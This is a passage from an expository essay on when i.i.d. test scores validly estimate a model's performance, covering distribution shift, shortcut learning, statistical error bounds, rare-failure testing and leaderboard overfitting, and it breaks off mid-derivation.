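# When i.i.d. testing is enough: artificial datasets, representative samples and the need for out-of-distribution tests

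## What i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests are, and what is in dispute

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a person. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example pairs an input with a correct answer, such as a photograph of a bird with the bird's name. The examples used to work out the rule are called the training data, and the finished rule is called the model.

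A model can score well on its training data just by storing them, so its score there is poor evidence about anything else. The usual remedy is to keep some examples out of training. Google's *Peril of Overfitting*, a page from the company's introductory course, describes the division in its plainest form: one subset for training the model and another, the test set, for testing it. The error rate is the share of test examples that the model gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write it as an average,

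$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ a test input, $y_i$ its correct answer and $\ell$ a penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this "empirical error" is the error rate. It is a fact about $n$ particular examples, and nobody cares much about those. The quantity people want is the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right],$$

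the average penalty over all the examples that might turn up, each weighted by its probability.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace its rise to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, began to judge projects by their scores on unseen data after too many grand promises about translation and machine vision had failed. The dispute is over when we can soundly infer $R$ from $\hat{R}$, and whether $R$ is the right quantity to estimate.

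### Independent and identically distributed

The standard condition for that step is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data can be independent without being identically distributed, and vice versa.

Examples are independent if no draw affects another. Twenty frames from one video are not independent, because frame 8 can be more or less predicted from frame 7. Shuffling the frames does not help. If ten go into training and ten into the test set, the model is tested on near copies of its training images. If all twenty go into the test set, they carry about as much information as one. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, describes a subtler case. A trader acts on a model's forecast, and the gain or loss affects which stock the trader looks at next, so the inputs are no longer independent. Images from a fixed camera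 in a forest are closer to independent, since the next bird to fly past has little to do with the last one, although Cho notes that a rare sighting can attract poachers, who then affect which birds appear. Dependence can sometimes be detected from the data alone. *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (2022) argues that if every item in a collection occurs exactly twice, the draws were almost certainly not i.i.d., because independent draws that produce pairs would also produce triples and quadruples.

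Examples are identically distributed if they all come from the same probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pair of input and answer. Training a model on summer photographs and using it on winter ones violates this condition, even if every photograph is independent of the others, because the training photographs contain no snow. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, gives an example of more gradual change, in which photographs of cars are taken over a few decades as the cars themselves change. The distribution can also change while the inputs look the same. Cho imagines a COVID-19 diagnosis model trained on symptoms from the winter of 2021 and still in use in the winter of 2024. A sick patient may cough just as before, but far fewer of the people who cough have the disease, so the model overestimates how likely it is.

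Alafate, Freund and colleagues (2020) ran into both failures in one project, described in *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing*. They were training a classifier to detect bad echo-sounder readings from ships that map the sea floor. With a random split, it reached an AUROC of 0.9975. (AUROC is the share of pairs of one bad and one good reading that a classifier ranks correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5.) They found this "unbelievably good", and accuracy fell sharply on a cruise absent from the training data. Human editors tend to mark long stretches of readings as bad, so a test reading usually had the same label as its neighbours in the training set, and the classifier could locate the stretch from the time of day or the latitude. When the team kept whole cruises, or runs of 100,000 readings, on one side of the split, the score dropped and predicted future performance better.

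That made the readings as independent as possible, but it did nothing to make them identically distributed. They came from 17 organisations working mostly in different regions, and a model trained on one organisation's data sometimes scored 0.5 or lower on another's.

### Training, test and target

An "i.i.d. test" uses examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data, usually by random splitting. But whether the score is useful depends on whether the test data has the same distribution as the target population, meaning the inputs, with their correct answers, about which someone wants to draw a conclusion.

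The literature often doesn't distinguish clearly between the training, test and target distributions. Cho uses one symbol for the distribution behind the training data and another for the inputs the model receives in use, and takes the held-out test set from a distribution assumed equal to both. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions, where "test" also covers the data the model will receive once deployed. Both choices are valid, but they cause problems when the three distributions differ. It is therefore safer to use "distribution shift" for any difference between the training or test data and the target population, and to say which data are meant.

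*No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) distinguishes the distribution the data were sampled from from the target distribution. The distinction matters for recommender systems, for example, which are meant to predict what each user would think of every item. The recorded ratings cover only items that users came across, often because of an earlier recommendation, and popular items dominate. A random split of those ratings gives a test set that matches the training set very closely but matches the target, in which all user-item pairs have equal weight, very badly.

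Two further terms complete the vocabulary. An o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) test uses examples from a distribution that differs from that of the training data. A representative test uses examples drawn at random from the target population, whatever the training data were. These overlap, as a bird classifier meant for one particular forest can illustrate:

| Training data | Test data | Training = test? | Test = target? | Kind of test |
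|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the forest | Random share of the same photographs | Yes | Yes | i.i.d. and representative |
| Photographs from a zoo | Random share of the same photographs | Yes | No | i.i.d. only |
| Photographs from a zoo | Random sample from the forest | No | Yes | o.o.d. and representative |
| Photographs from the forest | Paintings of birds | No | No | o.o.d. only |

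Whether a test is called "i.i.d." or "o.o.d." depends on the third column, but how useful its score is for the forest depends on the fourth. A fair amount of argument about the two kinds of test goes wrong by missing this distinction.

For a given set of training data, an i.i.d. test can come from only one distribution, and "o.o.d." covers all the others. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states that "There is no such thing as *the* OOD generalization setting". No model can be expected to generalize to some of these distributions. Cho constructs one in which the inputs stay the same, but the more probable an answer was in training, the less probable it becomes. The better a model has learned the original task, the worse it does there. An o.o.d. score therefore means little without an account of which shift produced it and why that shift matters.

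### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example of what an i.i.d. test can miss. The researchers wrote a program that places a star or a moon on a blank canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, and trained a neural network on 2,000 images of each. In the training images, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left quarter and moons only in the top left or bottom right.

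At least three rules sort these images correctly. One uses the object's shape. Another counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A third uses only the object's position. An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish these rules, because new images from the same program have the same layout and all three rules classify them correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues then made 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere. A plain, fully connected network, which had scored 100% on its training images, scored 51.0% on these. A location rule should do about that well, because a star placed at random lands in one of the "star" quarters half the time. The score is 20 correct answers above the 1,000 expected from guessing, which is within chance variation. The network had learned to use location, which the paper calls a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. data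 but fails on data where the intended rule would succeed.

They also trained a convolutional network, which checks for the same local patterns all over an image. Theirs averaged the results over the whole image before classifying it, which makes a location rule very hard to use. It scored 100% on both sets. This does not show that the network had learned shape, because an o.o.d. test rules out only the shortcuts that its particular shift disturbs. As described, only the positions changed. The moons were still smaller than the stars, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. Geirhos and colleagues say that randomising the sizes would expose such a network.

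They also concede that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". The 4,000 training images give no reason to prefer shape over location, so people's preference for shape must come from something other than the images.

### The call for o.o.d. tests

Geirhos and colleagues use this and many less artificial failures, such as a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, to argue that o.o.d. tests should become "the rule rather than the exception" across the field. They write that the i.i.d. assumption is "rarely justified" in real-world settings, and repeat a description of it as "the big lie in machine learning", which they credit to a 2017 workshop panel with the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. They hope that a simple and effective procedure will one day replace i.i.d. testing as the standard for benchmarks. They say a good o.o.d. test has a clear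 shift and a well-defined intended solution, and most current models struggle with it.

Others say much the same about the assumption. Yu and colleagues find distribution shifts "almost everywhere", for example when a recommender system trained on American users is offered to people in other countries. Cho thinks the training distribution rarely matches the one in deployment, "because the world changes". For generative AI, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the assumption "broken beyond repair".

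Critics of i.i.d. testing make two complaints, which need different answers. The first is that the world in which people use a model differs from the data on which they tested it, so the score is a bad forecast of how the model will perform. The second is that a good score can be poor evidence of ability, even if there is no such shift. Geirhos and colleagues compare a model to a pupil who learns a chapter by rote and gets a good mark in a multiple-choice exam. The mark may predict his next multiple-choice mark well, but it is poor evidence that he understands history.

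### The counter-argument

Defenders of i.i.d. testing can accept that real data often shift. They claim only that if the test examples are drawn at random from the target population, the score already estimates performance on that population, and no test on other data is needed to correct it.

Nickel argues that when researchers control how they collect data, and can draw a large enough test set i.i.d. from the target distribution, they can validate a model by its performance on that set "without making any further ontological commitments". They need no theory of how the model works or why the world has the patterns it has. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three requirements for this inference: the test data must be independent of the model, the test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. They don't require the training data to come from that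 distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter points out that once the model is fixed, finding its error rate is just a matter of estimating a mean, and standard results in probability bound how far off the estimate is likely to be. Lecture notes from Princeton compare the remaining error to that of an opinion poll. A pollster with a random sample of voters can estimate a party's share of the vote without knowing why people support it.

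Strictly speaking, this is a defence of representative tests. It applies to an i.i.d. test when the training data also came from the target population.

In the stars and moons example, the choice between the two scores depends on the target population. If the target is the output of the original program, the location rule never errs, and the 51.0% score on the moved images is accurate only for a different population. If the target is stars and moons in any position, the moved images are the representative test and 51.0% is the relevant score. The two scores do not conflict, since they concern different populations.

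This seems to meet the complaint about shift, to the extent that the condition holds. The complaint about ability is harder to dismiss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a large enough sample and test inputs that represent deployment as separate requirements. It adds a third, that passing be evidence of an underlying property of the system and not merely of its "having learned to pass". A defender may answer that an engineer who needs correct outputs on a known population has no use for this third requirement. It clearly matters, though, to a scientist who wants to know whether a network sees shapes.

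The condition is demanding, and Nickel states the argument carefully to show how seldom it applies. People now gather most large datasets by taking what some social system happens to produce, and he argues that testing on such data is invalid for most of the domain. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, warn that sampling has many pitfalls and that populations change, but then largely set both problems aside, as learning theory usually does. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, doubt that data in social settings come from any true distribution.

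Artificial datasets are the clearest case for the counter-argument because these doubts barely apply to them. The distribution is defined by a program, the generator, and its random numbers, so it is not a hypothesis about the world. The program can be written to make successive draws independent, and training and test data have the same distribution because the same code produced both. If the question concerns the generator's own output, the test data also match the target distribution, and anyone who needs a larger test set can run the program again. Tightly controlled physical processes come close. *A Computational Theory for Efficient Mini Agent Evaluation with Causal Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of testing computer processors, where engineers can pick chips and configurations at random from a single distribution. It also observes that a random number generator trivially satisfies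 the i.i.d. assumption, but that its outputs are "devoid of practical utility" if they don't reflect the domain of interest.

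## What a test on representative data proves, and how much mismatch it tolerates

The counter-argument rests on a short derivation from probability theory with three premises. Real tests usually satisfy these premises only roughly, so we need to know what each one contributes and how fast the conclusion weakens as a premise fails.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the premises "generalization conditions". The model must be independent of the test data, the test data must be drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of it. The classifier meant for birds in one forest fails the first condition if it was trained on the test photographs or chosen for its score on them.

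The sampling condition, as worded, does not mention the forest. Leo Breiman, the statistician who did much to make test-set accuracy the standard for judging models, likewise wrote in 2001 that the theory assumes only i.i.d. draws from some unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, conjecture that he meant the distribution "of prediction interest". On that reading, the draws must come from the target population, which the rest of the argument requires. They add that in the two decades since, people have often applied the method without even this assumption.

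### Why the score is right on average

Suppose the model $f$ is settled before anyone draws the test examples. Each example comes from the target distribution, so its expected penalty is $R(f)$ by definition. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R}(f)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_i), Y_i)\right] = R(f).$$

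Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. If many people repeated the test, each with a fresh sample, their scores would average out to the true error.

This line holds however $f$ was produced, whether it is a neural network with a billion parameters, a birdwatcher's rule of thumb or a coin flip. It could have learned from photographs of the forest, from photographs of a zoo, or from nothing, and it could use a shortcut. In every case the test score equals the true error on average, so a defender of representative tests needs no theory of the model. The line also doesn't require the test examples to be independent. Independence affects how widely the scores scatter around the true error, and therefore how much one should trust a single test.

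The result applies only to the one model that was tested. Dominitz and Manski stress that a training set is one of many samples that could have been drawn from the same population, and that a different sample would have produced a different model. They would rather assess a training method by its average performance over all possible training samples, and they think that a single split of the data "cannot yield generalizable lessons". Freiesleben and Zezulka, by contrast, accept that benchmark scores can support conclusions about which algorithms or design choices lead to lower errors. Dominitz and Manski's objection is fair when a researcher claims that one training method beats another after training only one model with each, but it doesn't apply when a forester wants to know whether to install this particular classifier.

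### How far off a single test is likely to be

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a bound on how far a sum of independent variables strays from its expectation when each variable stays within a known range. If every penalty lies between 0 and 1, dividing the sum by $n$ turns the bound into

$$P\left(\left|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)\right| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

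$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test items this gives 0.0136, so at most one such test in twenty will be off by more than about 1.4 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. A margin of one point requires about 18,400 items, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires about 1.8 million.

As with the average, the formula doesn't include the size of the model or the difficulty of the task, but it does include the range of the penalty. If the penalty is the financial cost of a wrong flood forecast, and one forecast in 100,000 costs more than all the others together, a sample of 10,000 will probably miss that forecast and the average penalty will look far too low.

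Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution of penalties between 0 and 1, including the worst case, in which the model is wrong half the time. For an ordinary error rate, the binomial distribution gives a narrower interval. The number of errors in $n$ independent trials follows this distribution, so the observed error rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate. For 500 errors in 10,000 items, this is 0.22 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%, less than a third as wide as the interval from Hoeffding's inequality.

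Comparisons between two models can be even more precise if both take the same test. Suppose one model makes 500 errors and the other 460. Their separate intervals overlap a good deal. But if the models differ in correctness on only 100 items, with the second model right on 70 and the first on 30, the difference of 0.4 points has a margin of only 0.2. The items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the difference.

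The guarantee covers only the average over the target population, not the error rate on any subgroup. If 1% of the forest's birds are owls, a sample of 10,000 photographs contains about 100 owls, so someone who cares mainly about owls has a test of only about 100 items. If five of those 100 are misclassified, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate on owls runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

### Rare failures

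Sometimes a system passes every trial. The observed error rate is then zero and the formula for the standard deviation also gives zero, which would be absurd as a margin of error. A different calculation works. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

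*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can rule out a risk above 1%, but not a risk of 0.5%.

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 million. The test labels must also be reliable. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 3,000 times in three million trials.

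*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns against the common practice of using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations, because this can lead to worse decisions. Someone choosing between two devices, neither of which has failed so far, might reject the better one merely because it has had fewer trials and so has a higher limit. The paper recommends expressing all the available information as a prior distribution, which describes what one believed about the rate before the trials, and then using the whole distribution that results.

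Engineers had trouble testing for rare failures long before the problem came up for neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for aircraft control, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. To meet it, a control program that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than about three inputs in $10^{15}$. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. A single failure would also be too little evidence for a sound decision.

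Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit from a Bayesian starting point. An observer who begins with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, should believe that it will survive another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A thousand failure-free hours thus give an even chance of a thousand more. To have the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours, this observer must first see a billion. An observer who tests for a thousand hours and ends up believing in a million must have more or less believed in the million at the start. The requirement is realistic, since Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ an hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

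Having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote does not reliably get round the limit, because the versions may not fail independently. If each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they do fail independently, two of them will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate of joint failure could be a thousand times higher and a test lasting 100 years would most likely not show it. They report an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Unless independence is built into the sampling, it is an empirical claim, and at these failure rates no feasible test can check it.

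These results set no fixed limit, because what is feasible depends on how many trials one can run. In a later note on the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that people credit them with hard numerical limits they never stated. Butler and Finelli themselves describe an exception. A system that receives one input a day, but that a tester can run in a tenth of a second, needs about 1.3 years of testing to reach the aircraft requirement. Many classifiers are of this kind, since they treat each input separately and a computer can process thousands a second. Littlewood and Strigini note that fast computers make very long simulated tests possible, and that the doubt is then about the test apparatus and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct.

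### When the test data only roughly match the target

So far the test examples have come from exactly the right distribution. If they come from a slightly different one, the score is an unbiased estimate of the error on that distribution, and the question is how much that error can differ from the error on the right one.

Write $P$ for the distribution of the test data and $Q$ for the target. A fixed model makes errors on a fixed set of examples, which we can call $E$. Its error rate on the test distribution is $P(E)$ and its error rate on the target is $Q(E)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event, and $E$ is an event, so

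$$\left|R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\right| = \left|Q(E) - P(E)\right| \le d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

The same bound holds for graded penalties between 0 and 1, because such a penalty is the average, over thresholds $u$ from 0 to 1, of a yes-or-no penalty that equals 1 when the graded penalty exceeds $u$ and 0 otherwise.

Say that the forest classifier has a true error rate of 5% on the population from which its test photographs came. The rangers then install a new type of camera, which supplies 2% of the photographs in use, and nobody has tested the model on its pictures. The total variation distance is at most 0.02, so the error in use lies between 3% and 7%. Here one can be more exact, because the other 98% of the photographs are as before. If $r$ is the unknown error rate on the new camera,

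$$R_Q(f) = 0.98 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times r,$$

which is 4.9% if the model never errs on the new pictures and 6.9% if it always does. This assumes nothing about what the new pictures look like. They could be paintings.

The estimate also has sampling error. With 500 errors in 10,000 items, sampling error alone gives a range of 4.6% to 5.4%, and allowing for the new camera widens this to roughly 4.5% to 7.3%. Most of that width comes from the new camera, so another 90,000 photographs from the old cameras would hardly narrow the range, but a few hundred from the new one would.

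The total variation bound allows for the worst possible model, so it is often far too pessimistic about the actual one. If every photograph in use has a date stamp in the corner and no test photograph does, the distance between the two distributions is 1, and the bound allows any error rate in use. But if the photographs are otherwise alike, a model that ignores the corner would perform just as well in use as on the test.

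A different bound suits populations that contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. Suppose that no example is more than $B$ times as frequent in the target as in the test data, so that $q(z) \le B\,p(z)$ for every example $z$. Then

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_z q(z)\,\ell(z) \le B \sum_z p(z)\,\ell(z) = B\,R_P(f),$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the model's penalty on example $z$. (For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.) The error grows at most $B$-fold.

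For instance, 5% of the test photographs might be taken at dusk, against 20% of the photographs in use, with the dusk photographs of the same kind in both. Then $B$ is 4, and a model with a 1% error rate on the test distribution has an error rate of at most 4% in use. It reaches 4% only if all its errors fall at dusk. A tester who knows the proportions can estimate the error rate in use without new data, by scoring the two groups separately and weighting each error rate by the group's share in use. Error rates of 0.5% by day and 10.5% at dusk average to 1% on the test distribution and 2.5% in use.

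If the target contains any input that the test distribution never produces, however rare, $B$ is infinite and the bound based on it gives no limit on the error. The total variation bound still works when new inputs are rare, but it adds a fixed amount to the error, which can be far too much for a claim about rare failures. If a system passes three million trials without a failure, its failure rate on the test distribution is below one in a million. If the target has the same inputs in proportions that differ at most fourfold, that limit rises to four in a million. If one input in a thousand comes from an untested source, the limit rises a thousandfold, to about one in a thousand.

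The same "nearly i.i.d." test data can be good enough for a claim about a 5% error rate but useless for a claim about one failure in a million. Littlewood and Strigini went further for software, arguing that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Neither $d_{TV}$ nor $B$ can be computed from the test data alone, because both compare the test distribution with the target. Information about the target has to come from how the sample was built, from records of what share of inputs each camera supplies, or from a sample of the target itself. A target sample allows statistical checks for a mismatch, but a check that finds no difference does not prove that the distance is small.

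### Test items that resemble one another

Suppose the distribution is right but the draws are not independent. The rangers collect their 10,000 test photographs as 500 bursts of 20, each burst showing one bird. A model that fails on one picture of a bird probably also fails on the next picture of the same bird.

The score remains unbiased, provided that the bursts are a fair sample of the forest. To see what happens to its precision, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the penalty on one item and $r$ the correlation between the penalties on two items from the same cluster of $m$. The variance of the sum over one cluster has $m$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ terms of size $r\sigma^2$. Adding up the clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives

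$$\text{Var}\left(\hat{R}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (m-1)r\right].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 it is 4.8, so the 10,000 photographs give as precise an estimate as about 2,080 independent ones. For a 5% error rate, the margin grows from 0.43 to 0.94 percentage points. If the penalties within a burst were always equal, $r$ would be 1 and the photographs would be equivalent to 500 independent ones.

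The correlation that matters is between the model's penalties, and it can be lower than the correlation between the images. Two pictures of one owl may look almost identical, but if a model's errors come from random sensor noise, its errors on the two pictures will be independent. The correlation can differ between two models on the same test set, so one has to estimate it from each model's results.

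Correlation within clusters reduces the effective sample size most when the clusters are large. One of the machine-learning competitions examined in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) had a test set of about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, all from seven people. Even if the correlation within a person were only 0.05, those recordings would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones. Adding a million recordings from the same seven people would not raise that number above 140, but adding recordings from more people would.

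The argument also does not strictly need independence. Freiesleben and Zezulka list several ways to relax it. For a series of measurements over time, one can assume stationarity, meaning that the probabilities do not depend on when the series starts, or ergodicity, meaning that the average over one long run settles at the average over the distribution. One can also treat the test data as a random sample from an actual, finite population, such as all the photographs in the rangers' archive. This helps if one doubts that data in social settings come from any "true" distribution, because it requires only a list of the population and a way to draw items from it with equal probability. Hoeffding's bound still holds, even if no item can be drawn twice.

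Draws from a finite list without replacement are not independent, since each draw changes what is left. They are still exchangeable, which means that every order of the results is equally probable. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable too. Exchangeability is enough for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The user sets aside some calibration examples with known answers and measures how badly the model's output fits the correct answer in each. The user then finds a cut-off below which about 90% of these misfits lie and, for a new input, lists every answer whose misfit is under the cut-off. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, the misfit of its correct answer is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so the list contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time.

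Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani worked out in 2023 what remains of this promise when the data are not exchangeable. In the simplest case, with all examples weighted equally, the coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}\left(Z, Z^{i}\right),$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the promised coverage, $Z$ is the whole data set including the new example, and $Z^i$ is the same data set with the new example and calibration example $i$ swapped. If swapping makes no difference to the probabilities, every distance is zero and the original promise returns. For independent examples, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between example $i$ and the new one. If the conditions drift so slowly that this is never more than 1%, a promised 90% becomes at least 88%. One can also give older examples less weight, so that their larger distances count for less, as long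 as one chooses the weights without looking at the data. As with the error bounds above, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the mismatch, and someone has to know the mismatch to use it.

### Using the same test set again and again

The assumption that the model is independent of the test data fails most clearly when test items end up in the training data, a particular worry with language models. It can also fail when only the organisers have seen the test items, because scores reveal information about those items.

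If researchers fix $k$ models in advance and test them all on the same $n$ items, the margin of error grows slowly with $k$. The chance that at least one score is off by more than a given amount is at most $k$ times the chance for a single model, so the margin becomes $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 items, it grows from 1.4 points for one model to 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

The problem is worse if later models depend on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so that no method can truly do better than 50%. A contestant submits 1,000 random lists of answers, and about half score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The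 resulting list will score about 57% on the test but 50% on fresh questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind and proposes a defence. Its leaderboard publishes a new score only when a submission beats the best earlier one by a clear margin, so lucky fluctuations mostly go unreported.

Ordinary researchers don't submit random lists, and the best evidence of how much they overfit to a test set comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants get no feedback from the private part until the end, so the gap between the two scores measures how far they have fitted their models to the public part.

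Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points either way and was as often negative as positive, as expected from chance. Five competitions had larger gaps. The organisers of one confirmed that its split was not i.i.d., three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, and the fifth was the one with seven people's brain recordings. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting to the public part. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, public scores overstated private ones by about a point. A finer statistical test found gaps larger than chance would explain in most of the competitions they examined closely, but with test sets of 200,000 items even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues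 concluded that a test set of at least 10,000 items gives reasonable protection, and that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

There are counterexamples. In a Kaggle contest on data about the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) presents the competitions with the largest average gaps as a warning about static test sets. But cases chosen for their large gaps can't show how common such gaps are, and noise alone can lower a team's rank when many contestants have nearly equal scores.

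Reusing a test set may also be riskier elsewhere than the Kaggle results suggest. Overfitting the public part of a Kaggle test set doesn't help a contestant win, but on a benchmark with no private part it raises the score that gets reported. Benchmarks also stay in use for years, and some are small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With 100 items, Hoeffding's margin is 14 points for a single model and 25 points for 10,000 models fixed in advance. The ARC Prize models were not fixed in advance, so even the 25-point margin is not guaranteed.

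Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, question a popular explanation of the good news from Kaggle, which is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the current best and so behave as if they were using Blum and Hardt's leaderboard. They reply that modern benchmarks often have many notions of "best". Suppose three models arrive in turn, with error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, then 40% and 40%, then 90% and 10%. If the leaderboard averages the tasks equally, only the second model improves on what came before. If users may weight the tasks as they like, the third also sets a record for anyone who cares mainly about the second task, and each new record releases information about the hidden items.

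In the worst case, the number of test items needed to track the best score provably depends on the number of criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the requirement grows like the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it does for models fixed in advance. If the number of criteria also grows, even as slowly as that logarithm, the requirement grows like the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies the logarithm by 1.5 and the square root by 10.

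Allouah and Duchi then attacked four benchmarks for large language models. They took two existing models and made thousands of random rules for sending each question to one or the other. They submitted these rules, kept those that the leaderboard showed were doing well, and combined them by majority vote. The combined rule never came first on held-out questions. But it came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials when the leaderboard published task-by-task scores for each submission unless an earlier one had matched or beaten it on every task. When the leaderboard published only overall averages that set a new record, the combined rule came first on the reused questions in 49% of trials, with a range from under 1% to 76% across the four benchmarks.

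This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. Their result limits what one can infer from Kaggle, where a single number usually decided the ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that some dependence between models and test data is tolerable, but with wider error bounds and larger samples. The surest remedy is to draw a new sample from the same target population after the model is final, because the new test set satisfies the premise regardless of how the old one was used.

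## Artificial datasets: when the assumption holds by construction

The guarantee in the last section assumes that the data come from some distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, argue that for most data no such distribution exists. In one of their examples, a bank predicts loan defaults from millions of records. Only three people in the records share a certain detailed profile, which includes a very high income, and two of them defaulted. If the "true distribution" is the frequencies in the whole population, the next applicant with that profile has a two-in-three chance of default. No sensible bank would refuse the loan on that basis, and one more record would change the figure to a half or three quarters. The figure also depends on whether the population covers ten years of records or twenty, and the data don't determine which to use.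 Höltgen and Williamson conclude that people construct distributions from data, and that the usual account is wrong to treat data as coming from distributions.

They propose to reason instead about finite populations, such as the rangers' photo archive in the last section. A model is trained on a sample of the records, and they ask how well it does on the rest. They adapt a theorem by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik to show that, if the sample is large enough for the kind of model, the error on the sample is close to the error on the remaining records for the vast majority of possible samples. The proof only involves counting samples, so it requires no probabilities.

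They also borrow an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which gives the cost of a bad draw. For a sample of $n$ records from a population of $N$,

$$\hat{R} - R_N = \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}},$$

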